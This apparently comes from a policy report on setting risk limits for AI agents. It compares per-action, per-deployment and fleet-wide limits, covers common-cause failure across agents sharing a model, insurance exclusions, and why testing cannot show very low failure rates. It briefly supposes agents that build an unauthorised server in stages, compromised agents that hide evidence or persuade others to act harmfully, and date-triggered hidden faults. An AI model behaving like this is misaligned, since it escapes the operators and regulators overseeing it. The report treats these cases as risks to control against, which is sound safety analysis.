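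A per-action limit controls how reliable each action is, and a regulator can set one before anyone knows how popular an agent will be. But it doesn't account for the number of actions, and it applies equally to very different actions. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, sorted agents' actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders. Chen then tested a system that sets money aside against possible losses before it lets an agent act. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority varied 22-fold among four test environments.

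An operator can meet a per-action limit by adding harmless actions. If A's agents looked up every appointment several more times, bringing their total to 25 million actions a year, the rate of serious harm would fall to one in 10 million actions, but 2.5 patients a year would still be seriously harmed.

Limiting risk per task prevents an operator from gaining a larger allowance by adding steps to a task, but the operator can still divide one task into four and claim four allowances. Tasks also change over time. Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task in its coding agent, Claude Code, rose by about 25% in seven months. The agent's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. If tasks come to include more actions, a fixed per-task limit becomes stricter for each action, but each failure may also do more harm.

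When a harm takes several steps, repeated attempts can be far more dangerous than one attempt suggests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) shows that the growth in risk depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. For example, an agent might be able to set up its own unauthorised server in three stages, with a 1% chance of completing each. One attempt from the beginning would have a one-in-a-million chance of success. If every failure erases all progress, the chance of success over 1,000 attempts is about 0.1%. If the agent can resume from the last stage it completed, the chance is 99.7%. A limit per attempt would treat both cases the same.

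### Deployments and people

A yearly limit for each deployment caps the total harm one operator causes. It is also practical, because the operator chooses the agents' tools and can usually count what they do. The limit becomes harder to apply when agents deal with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues warn that these interactions can cause failures outside the reach of any single organisation's controls.

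The cap does not protect small groups. A hundred harms a year would mean a risk of 1 in 1 million for each of B's users, but 1 in 10 for each of A's patients. The cap also does not limit the number of deployments. If B's operator divided its service among 1,000 subsidiaries, each would cause 73 harms a year and meet the cap of 100.

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes the same trick with money. Suppose an insurer charges an operator half of whatever its agent refunds beyond the first $100 in one account or session. A refund of $1,000 would cost the operator $450, but ten refunds of $100 in ten new sessions would cost nothing. Chen proposes adding up the refunds from all accounts and sessions under common control and charging half the total, which is $500 however the operator divides the refunds.

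Adding up sessions is not enough if the operator can move work to a related company or wait for a new year. A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), recommends related-party rules and rolling time windows. With a calendar-year cap, an operator could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January. A cap on any 12 consecutive months prevents that.

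A regulator also needs a test for whether two deployments should count as one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, describe an AI system's situation by its intended use and environment, the resources it can reach, and its permissions. If B's 1,000 subsidiaries matched on all of these and had the same owner, the regulator could reasonably treat them as one deployment.

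Limits per affected person protect small groups like A's patients, but they do not cap the total risk. They are also the hardest to check, because agents affect people who never signed up for them, such as someone who receives an email meant for a patient. The operator can lower the *average* risk by counting more people. If A added 4,000 relatives who receive appointment reminders, its average would fall from 1 in 400 to 1 in 2,000 with no change in the harm. A limit on the risk to the most exposed person avoids this problem.

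A personal limit for each deployment also leaves out the combined risk to someone who deals with many agents. American radiation rules address the same problem. *10 CFR 20*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, is meant to limit a person's total dose from licensed and unlicensed sources, excluding natural background radiation. The 2018 edition also requires most licensees to keep the dose from their own air emissions to no more than 0.1 millisieverts a year for the most exposed member of the public. This is a tenth of the general limit for the public, which leaves room for doses from other sources.

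### Fleets

A yearly limit for a fleet would cover A and B together if they used the same model. It is the only one of the five limits that includes all the harm from a fault in that model. But A's 2.5 harms are about 0.003% of the fleet's total, so the risk to A's patients could rise tenfold without much change in the fleet's figure.

The model's developer is best placed to count the fleet's actions, though it cannot count copies that other people have downloaded. The developer also has a reason to rename a slightly retrained model and call it a separate fleet. Operators may also misreport which model they use. In Chen's example, an operator saves $200 by declaring a more reliable model than the one it runs, and has a 30% chance of being caught. The penalty must be at least $667 to remove the expected gain, and much larger if the regulator rarely checks.

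### Should the limit per action fall as volume grows?

A regulator could keep a limit per action but make it depend on *N*, the number of actions a deployment takes in a year. Three simple rules give very different results for A and B:

| Rule | Limit per action for A | Limit per action for B | A's expected harms | B's expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same limit for everyone | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 2.5 | 73,000 |
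| 1/N | 4 × 10^-7 | 1.4 × 10^-11 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/√N, starting from A's limit of 4 × 10^-7 | 4 × 10^-7 | 2.3 × 10^-9 | 1 | 171 |

The same limit for everyone is easy to understand and does not favour small companies over large ones. If 29,200 companies of A's size did B's work, they would cause 73,000 harms in total, the same number as B. The objection is that total harm grows in proportion to use, just as the total risk from satellites grows with the number launched, even if each one meets the limit on re-entry risk.

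Under the 1/N rule, each deployment may cause one expected harm a year, whatever its size. This gives the public a firm limit on the harm from any one operator. But those 29,200 small companies would together be allowed 29,200 expected harms a year, while B would be allowed only one for doing the same work. The rule would penalise B for its size even if B were much safer than its small competitors.

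B's operator would also struggle to prove that B met the limit. In one calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 92,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. At that ratio, B would need about 670 billion trials, or nine years of its own actions.

The 1/√N rule is a compromise in which a hundredfold increase in volume permits ten times as much harm. It has the same form as Milvy's formula for carcinogens and, like that formula, does not follow from any principle. The amount of harm it permits also depends on the limit set for A. If that limit were one in a million instead of 4 × 10^-7, B would be allowed to cause 427 harms a year instead of 171.

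The rules also differ in how an operator could evade them. The next table shows what would happen if B's operator reported its service as 1,000 equal deployments, or if it counted every action as ten:

| Rule | B's permitted harms | Reported as 1,000 deployments | Each action counted as ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same limit for everyone | 73,000 | 73,000 | 730,000 |
| 1/N | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1/√N | 171 | about 5,400 | about 540 |

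If the risk limit per action were the same for everyone, an operator could raise its total allowed risk by splitting one action into several, so a regulator would have to enforce a definition of an action. If the limit were proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of actions in a deployment, the operator could instead split the deployment, and the regulator would have to enforce a definition of a deployment. A limit proportional to 1/√N would require enforcing both definitions, though the operator would gain less from either kind of splitting.

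### Harm from the people and tools that agents replace

Strict limits can also cause harm by keeping a safer service off the market. Suppose that nurses, call centres and older software previously did B's work and caused three serious harms for every million equivalent actions. B would then reduce serious harms from 219,000 a year to 73,000. Unless its operator could make the agents 73,000 times safer, the 1/N rule would forbid the service, and 146,000 more people would be hurt each year than if B were allowed. Even the 1/√N rule would require agents 427 times safer. According to a chapter published by the National Academies, caution about an uncertain risk may not protect people if it increases their exposure to a known one.

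Banning B would also forgo benefits other than safety. B may advise people who could not otherwise get an appointment, and a ban would leave them without any advice.

As with driverless taxis, the safety argument applies only to the work that B takes over from something more dangerous. If that work makes up less than a third of its actions, B increases total harm, and only its other benefits could justify allowing it. An operator that wants credit for preventing harm should therefore have to show what people did before the agents were deployed and whether they have stopped doing it. Even then, lower total harm would not justify a high risk to any one person.

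### A combined rule

Since each unit misses something that another one covers, a regulator could use several together. No regulator has adopted the rule below. It is a synthesis of limits from other fields, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that it applies to all health agents in one country, which are B and 100 deployments identical to A:

1. The most exposed person may run at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm per year from any one deployment.
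2. All the deployments together may cause at most 1,000 expected serious harms a year, and each receives a share of this total.
3. Both limits are 100 times stricter for death and permanent injury.
4. The operator has to reassess the risk whenever its yearly volume doubles.

The ceiling for each person is ten times the HSE's limit for the public, because that limit concerns deaths and most serious harms are not fatal. To apply the ceiling, we assume that the most exposed person is subject to four times the average number of actions and that B's share of the yearly total is 900 harms.

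| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year for the most exposed person | 10,000 | 2,920 |
| Highest rate per action under the personal ceiling | 1 × 10^-7 | 3.4 × 10^-7 |
| Highest rate per action under B's share of the total | – | 1.2 × 10^-8 |
| Expected serious harms a year at the stricter limit | 0.25 | 900 |
| Improvement needed on one in a million | 10 times | 81 times |

A has to improve because of the risk to its patients, and B because of its size. B's limit per action is about eight times stricter than A's, compared with 29,200 times stricter under 1/N. At that limit, B's average user would have a risk of about 1 in 111,000 a year.

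A total of 1,000 would be too low if B prevented 146,000 harms a year. In that case, the regulator should permit more at first, explain why, and lower the total as the agents improve. It should not relax the personal ceiling in exchange.

### Stricter limits for severe and irreversible harm

If 5% of the serious harms were deaths or permanent injuries, both deployments would still exceed the stricter limit for such harms fivefold after meeting the general one. Their operators could focus on the few irreversible actions.

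*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for agents, offers a starting point for finding those actions. It gives each kind of action a weight between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to reverse:

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0 |
| Editing a file that keeps its earlier versions | 0.10 |
| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
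| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1 |

The weights do not measure severity. Permanently deleting a holiday photograph and permanently deleting the only record of a patient's allergy both score 1. Stix and colleagues rate events by how badly they affect people and how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun, and a regulator would need to do the same.

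Operators could ask a person to approve each irreversible action. Only 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, although its own model classified them and almost half the calls were for software engineering. If the same share applied to health agents, A would take 80 irreversible actions each working day, which one employee could review. B would take 1.6 million a day. If each review took 30 seconds, B would need about 1,700 reviewers on duty every day, and some of them would approve mistakes.

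Regulators can also ask less of deployments that pose little risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends exempting an activity that uses radiation if its risk is low and likely to remain so, or if regulation would bring no net benefit. For riskier activities, an operator may only have to notify the regulator, or may need to register or obtain a licence. The IAEA does not allow exemptions for uses whose benefits do not justify the harm, such as adding radioactive material to toys. An agent that only reads public information could be exempt on similar grounds, provided the regulator left room for such agents in the yearly total.

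### How to divide the total

The regulator has to divide the 1,000 harms among the 101 deployments, and the obvious methods give very different shares:

| Method | Share of each deployment like A | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| In proportion to √N | 3.7 | 631 |
| In proportion to actions | 0.034 | 997 |
| In proportion to people affected | 0.010 | 999 |

Equal shares would let A hurt about 1% of its patients a year, far above the personal ceiling, while giving B almost nothing. They would also reward B's operator for splitting its service. Dividing by number of actions would again reward operators for adding harmless actions. Dividing by number of people is fairer to B's users, but it would require A to be 25 times safer than the personal ceiling requires, for a negligible reduction in the national total.

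A sensible compromise is to let each small deployment cause as much harm as its personal ceiling permits. The 100 deployments like A would account for 25 of the 1,000 harms. B could be allowed 900, and the regulator could hold back 75 for new companies, exempt agents and errors in the estimates. If many more small deployments opened, the regulator would have to reduce B's share or tighten everyone's limit.

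Companies could also trade their shares of the limit. Those that could reduce harm cheaply would do so and sell the shares they no longer needed. The personal ceiling would stop buyers from concentrating the risk on a few people. Any limit above zero already gives companies free permission to cause some injuries, but some people will object to a market in that permission.

An operator can divide its share further. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes separate risk budgets for an AI system's data, hardware and models, which add up to the system's total. It also requires the organisation to check that the law allows the intended use before setting any budget, so a company could not use spare allowance to justify a prohibited kind of agent.

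### When to reassess

The EU's chemicals law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), already requires a company to supply more data on a substance when the amount it makes or imports reaches each of four thresholds: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. When it reaches the next threshold, it must immediately tell the European Chemicals Agency what further information the company needs.

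The law counts tonnes per manufacturer or importer, so ten companies could each import 99 tonnes of the same substance without any reaching the 100-tonne threshold. For agents, the regulator would need to count volume across the whole fleet as well as for each deployment.

Higher volume multiplies a known risk and also brings requests that no test included. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that much of the danger often comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to produce a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance of meeting at least one such request in the same way as the chance of at least one harm in a run of actions.

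Suppose one request in 100,000 has a 10% chance of causing harm and all the others are safe. The average risk per request is one in a million, but a trial of 1,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including a dangerous one. With 100,000 requests the chance is 63%, and with a million it is almost certain.

Forecasts can partly fill this gap. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk of the most dangerous request among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a tenfold error could mean that B causes 9,000 harms instead of the expected 900. The operator should therefore check its forecast against real results as the service grows.

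How often it should do so depends on how much work a review takes. A deployment that grew from A's size to B's would go through 14 reviews if each doubling triggered one, but four if each tenfold increase did. OpenAI's Codex grew up to eightfold between June and October 2026, which would have meant up to three reviews under the doubling rule and none under the tenfold rule. Doubling seems the better choice for agents that can cause serious harm, while tenfold growth may be enough for those that only read or draft. A new model or wider permissions should also trigger a review, since either can change the risk suddenly without any growth in volume.

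Operators would sometimes have a reason to underreport their volume. If a company moves to a lower tonnage band while the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) is evaluating its file, the company must prove how much of the chemical it made or imported in the previous calendar year, according to ECHA's *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022). An agent operator could likewise be required to support a lower figure with its model provider's bills, which record how much it used the model.

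## What changes when all the agents run the same model?

Agents that run the same model may all make the same mistake at once, which makes a disaster more likely without changing the average number of harms. A regulator therefore also needs to know how much of each agent's risk comes from causes that affect the whole fleet.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call this problem *common-cause failure*, which the IAEA defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry developed many of the methods for analysing it, starting with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

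The simplest of these methods, the *beta-factor method*, divides a component's probability of failure, *Q*, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable every similar component at once, and the rest is independent:

shared part = β × Q

independent part = (1 − β) × Q

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. If β is 10%, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both. That is 100 times the independent figure, and a third pump would hardly reduce it because the flood would disable that pump too.

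*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to software in control systems. It distinguishes the shared cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism that makes that cause affect several components together. With AI agents, the cause might be a flaw in the model, and the coupling mechanism might be an update that reaches every copy on the same night. Copies of a model share its flaws, but they fail together only if they meet the conditions that trigger those flaws. So β can be well below 100% even when every agent runs the same model.

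The method is crude, because it assumes that a shared cause disables everything. A real fault might affect 3% of a fleet.

### A million agents and one expected death

Imagine a million agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing one death. The table compares a fleet whose agents fail independently with one whose agents fail only together:

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
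|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance of ten or more deaths in a year | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance of a million deaths in a year | practically zero | 1 in 1 million |

A fleet whose agents all fail together would almost certainly have a better safety record than one whose agents fail independently, until a joint failure killed a million people. A regulator who looked only at past deaths would therefore wrongly worry more about the second fleet.

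Britain's F-N line for major industrial accidents limits accidents that kill N or more people to a frequency of 0.01/N per year, starting at 50 deaths. It would allow an accident that kills a million people at most once in 100 million years. The fleet whose agents fail together exceeds this limit a hundredfold. The fleet whose agents fail independently passes because none of its accidents kills 50 people.

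This result depends on where the line starts. If the regulator extended it down to a single death, it would allow one fatal accident every 100 years, and the independent fleet would also exceed that limit a hundredfold. The line has no scale aversion, so it does not treat one large disaster as worse than many small accidents that kill the same number of people in total. HSE also wrote the criterion for individual industrial sites, and a million deaths is far more than the 50 in the criterion.

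The line is still useful for limiting β. In a fleet with both kinds of failure, the million-death accident has a probability of β × 10^-6 a year, which meets the line's limit only if β is 1% or less. At 10%, the fleet exceeds the limit tenfold, even though 90% of its risk comes from independent failures.

The same test applies to less extreme accidents. Suppose a faulty update to the imaginary consumer health assistant with 100 million users would kill 500 of them. The limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 per year. If the operator updates the assistant every month, each update can have at most a 1 in 600,000 chance of containing such a fault.

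### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An operator could try to reduce β by using models from several companies, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors with accurate models from other companies.

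Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. One employer's mistake about an applicant does limited damage, but the same mistake by all 20 leaves the applicant without an interview.

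Knowing how often models give the same wrong answers is not enough to tell how often they all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on how similar errors were between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

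Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

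There is also evidence that different models can make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks (0.12), although a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. In tests of computer code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. This does not necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, because the code tests measured which inputs made a program fail, not which wrong answer a model chose. Programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

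Choosing models carefully can reduce shared errors, but the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors will differ. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between the models. To find out whether models share errors on its own tasks, an operator would have to test them together on those tasks.

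None of these studies measures β for serious harm. They use questions that models often get wrong, while an agent's most dangerous failures should be rare and may have different causes.

### Nagaraj and Lee's theory of fleets

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the mathematics of bank losses to agents. The authors work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and the work is preliminary. They start from the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, which multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt lost and the amount owed. For an agent, this becomes

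expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity is lower if someone can detect the harm in time and undo it. Reach is how much the action can affect, for example how many accounts or patient records.

Multiplying the averages of these three quantities can underestimate the harm, because one attack may increase all three at once. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it act harmfully, hide the evidence and gain access to more accounts. In one simulation, the expected loss was $1,775 per session, while multiplying the averages gave $838. Attacks affected 3% of all sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

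For a fleet, Nagaraj and Lee divide each agent's harm into its own random errors and a *common shock* that affects every agent. They measure risk by the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose that each agent's own errors cause 0.15 units of harm on average, and that a shock with a 3% probability adds one unit for every agent. The expected harm is 0.18 units per agent. In a very large fleet, the agents' own errors average out to almost exactly 0.15, but the shock is present in three-fifths of the worst cases:

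0.15 + (3/5 × 1) = 0.75

Adding more agents cannot reduce this figure. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

Agents can also pass failures to one another, for instance through shared passwords. An outbreak stays small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, but it can reach about 80% of the fleet if the average is two. Dividing the fleet into eight isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to 10% of the fleet, but an attacker could start one in every group.

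Isolation also has to cover the messages that agents send each other. Suppose a compromised agent passes the problem to an average of 0.8 others through technical links and uses messages to persuade an average of 0.4 more to act harmfully. Neither route alone would sustain a large outbreak, but together they could spread the problem to 31% of the fleet, assuming that an agent persuaded by a message can then spread it by both routes.

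Using different models would not remove every shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents copy each other more in a crisis, which would make their behaviour correlated even if they ran different models. In an experiment they cite, language models without special instructions followed the crowd less often than human professionals did, but nobody has tested whether this changes under stress.

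All the parameters are illustrative. The probability of a common shock is the most important number in the theory, and it is also the hardest to estimate because an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none. Nor can an operator tell from data on total harm whether agents failed together because of a shared flaw or because one affected the next.

### When can monitoring prevent irreversible harm?

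Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. If irreversible catastrophes happen at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one over a period *T* is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

In the model, this chance stays the same however many monitors the operator uses and however quickly they react. Only changing what the agents can do can lower Λ. For example, a trading firm can have its order system reject any order above a fixed size.

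The proof assumes that the irreversible action takes no time and that nothing the operator does while the agents are running affects its rate. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the main question is how often they are true. They are reasonable for a payment that becomes final as soon as the agent sends it, but not for one that takes a day to settle if the bank can spot and cancel it within an hour. Nagaraj and Lee accept this exception, though they count a deliberate delay as prevention.

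Reviewing actions before they happen can reduce harm, but in one simulation it was far from sufficient. Reviewers stopped 90% of the harmful actions they examined, which reduced the number of irreversible transfers. But they could not examine everything, and even with as much review as the simulation allowed, about 660 catastrophic transfers remained per million sessions.

The formula also gives the chance of *at least one* catastrophe, not the number of victims. Suppose the million deaths in the earlier example would occur evenly over 24 hours. If monitoring led the operator to stop the fleet after one hour, the toll would fall to about 42,000. The accident would still exceed the extended British limit, but by a factor of about four instead of 100.

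### Why insurers fear simultaneous losses

An insurer may be able to cover independent losses but not losses that happen all at once, even if expected claims are the same. Suppose it insures 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an agent's mistake. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the year's claims will almost certainly stay below $150 million. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

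According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a failure by an AI provider that caused a thousand losses at once.

Many insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, says US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so. W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG got approval for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. In July 2026 the organisation that writes many standard US policies confirmed it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

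Insurers are retreating from AI coverage partly because they fear simultaneous losses, but also because they have few past claims from which to set prices and often cannot tell how their customers use AI. Chubb's policy is clearer evidence of the fear of simultaneous losses, because it covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread incidents at once.

These exclusions could leave victims without compensation in the largest accidents. A report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for agents, describes a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The event is hypothetical, and the company benefits from demand for such insurance. But specialist AI policies currently pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so even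 a much smaller event could exceed their limits.

Governments have backed private insurance for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and CSIS proposes something similar for catastrophic AI losses. It acknowledges that nuclear accidents are easier to insure this way, because the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator. A flaw in a model could appear in thousands of companies with no common regulator. A government guarantee would also give developers less reason to prevent such a flaw, unless they paid for the guarantee in proportion to the risk.

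### Varied models, staged updates and separate permissions

Running a fleet on several models makes the largest possible accident smaller, but it also creates more ways for an accident to start. Suppose that the million agents use ten unrelated models equally, and that each model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of making all its agents fail together:

| | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
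| Deaths in the accident | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Frequency per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Times over the extended British limit | 100 | 100 |
| Times over the extended Dutch limit | 1 billion | 100 million |

Variety makes no difference under the British limit, because the accident is ten times smaller but ten times more frequent. It does help under the Dutch limit, which counts large accidents as disproportionately bad. But variety can also increase the expected number of deaths. If half the agents moved to a model that failed twice as often, expected deaths would rise from 1 to 1.5 a year. Each operator has a good reason to choose the safest model available, even if they all end up with the same one.

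A second model may be more useful as a check on the first. If the checker independently missed one harmful action in 100, it would reduce harm a hundredfold. If it always missed 10% of the harmful actions because it shared the first model's errors, and missed one in 100 of the rest, harm would fall only about ninefold. Shared errors also limit the value of votes among models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Each extra model also makes the agents more expensive to run.

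Staging updates is a cheaper way to limit the harm from a shared fault. An operator can give a new version to 1% of its agents for a week before releasing it to the rest. If a dangerous fault appears during that week, the operator can stop the release before it reaches the other 99%. Meanwhile, those agents keep any faults the update was meant to correct. If an old fault causes ten serious harms a day across the fleet, the week's delay allows about 69 that an immediate release would have prevented. Waymo's recall showed the advantage of correcting a whole fleet quickly. Operators could therefore stage ordinary updates but release urgent corrections faster. Staging does not help with a fault that stays hidden during the trial, such as one triggered by a particular date.

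Separating permissions limits the damage even if every agent fails. A hospital could let one group of agents read patient records and another propose prescriptions, while only a pharmacist could approve a dangerous dose. This does not require an estimate of β, which makes it the best of these remedies for severe, irreversible harm. The hospital loses some of the agents' speed and has to pay the pharmacist. It must also ensure that the agents cannot get around the restriction by persuading one another.

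Permissions for individual agents have to account for the size of the fleet. If each of a million agents may send payments of up to $1,000 without approval, a shared fault could cause them to send $1 billion before anyone noticed. The operator would therefore also need to limit the fleet's combined payments.

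## Can very low failure rates be shown before deployment?

Testing can show that an agent fails less than about once in 10,000 tries, or once in a million if the tests are cheap to run and a computer can judge the results. Many of the limits considered so far are much stricter. For the strictest, an operator would have to run more trials than the number of tasks the agent would perform in its first two years of use, so some of the evidence has to come from forecasts and from the agent's record after deployment.

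### The rule of three

Suppose that an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible value of p is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if no failures occur in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure. If 300 patients in a row survive an operation, the surgeon can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below 1 in 100. Mantel and Bryan did the same calculation for mice at 99% confidence, and RAND's figure of 275 million miles for self-driving vehicles also follows from the rule.

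| Limit per action | Clean trials needed | Cost at one cent per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $30 million |
| 1.4 × 10^-11 | about 220 billion | $2.2 billion |

The last row shows the 1/N rule's limit for Deployment B, the hypothetical health assistant with 100 million users. The test would require as many actions as B performs in three years.

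Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials if there are no failures, and about 4.7 million if there is one. An agent can also pass by luck. If 20 developers each tested an agent with a failure rate of exactly one in a million, on average about one would get through three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a standard correction. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, each trial counts as 0.29 of an independent one. Three million trials without a failure would then support an upper limit of about 3.4 failures per million.

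Finally, someone has to check the results for failures. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of three million results would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Developers therefore often use another AI model as the judge. They then have to measure how many failures the judge misses, because if it misses half, the test needs twice as many trials.

### Why testing can't show one in a billion

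Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to accumulate those hours, and developers of such systems could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

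One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

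Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But to show that the failures are independent, engineers have to look for joint failures, which are as rare as the rate they are trying to prove. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then 1,000 times as frequent as independence would imply, yet a 100-year test would probably reveal none. An operator who uses a second AI model to check the first has the same difficulty.

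Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for a time *t* without failing. Their answer was

chance of no failure during a further time s = t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The same formula gives an agent that has taken three million actions without causing harm a 50% chance of taking another three million harmlessly, but only a 0.3% chance of taking another billion. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that people could dispute how they had represented ignorance, but no reasonable alternative would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

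Someone with good reason to trust the program could start from a more favourable belief, but a developer's past successes provide only limited reason. If ten products made by the same method all met the required standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11 in 12. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each AI model can do things that its predecessor could not.

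Computing has since become much cheaper, and AI agents are easy to copy. A million copies could complete Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours in about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that much longer simulated tests had become feasible. The main doubts were now whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the software that judged the results was correct, and more trials do not remove those doubts.

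### What aviation relies on instead

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance that contains the one-in-a-billion figure, accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. Manufacturers may instead use *development assurance*, a planned and systematic process for finding and correcting errors in a system's requirements, design and construction. This process must be more rigorous when a malfunction could do more harm. The FAA generally considers a numerical analysis insufficient by itself.

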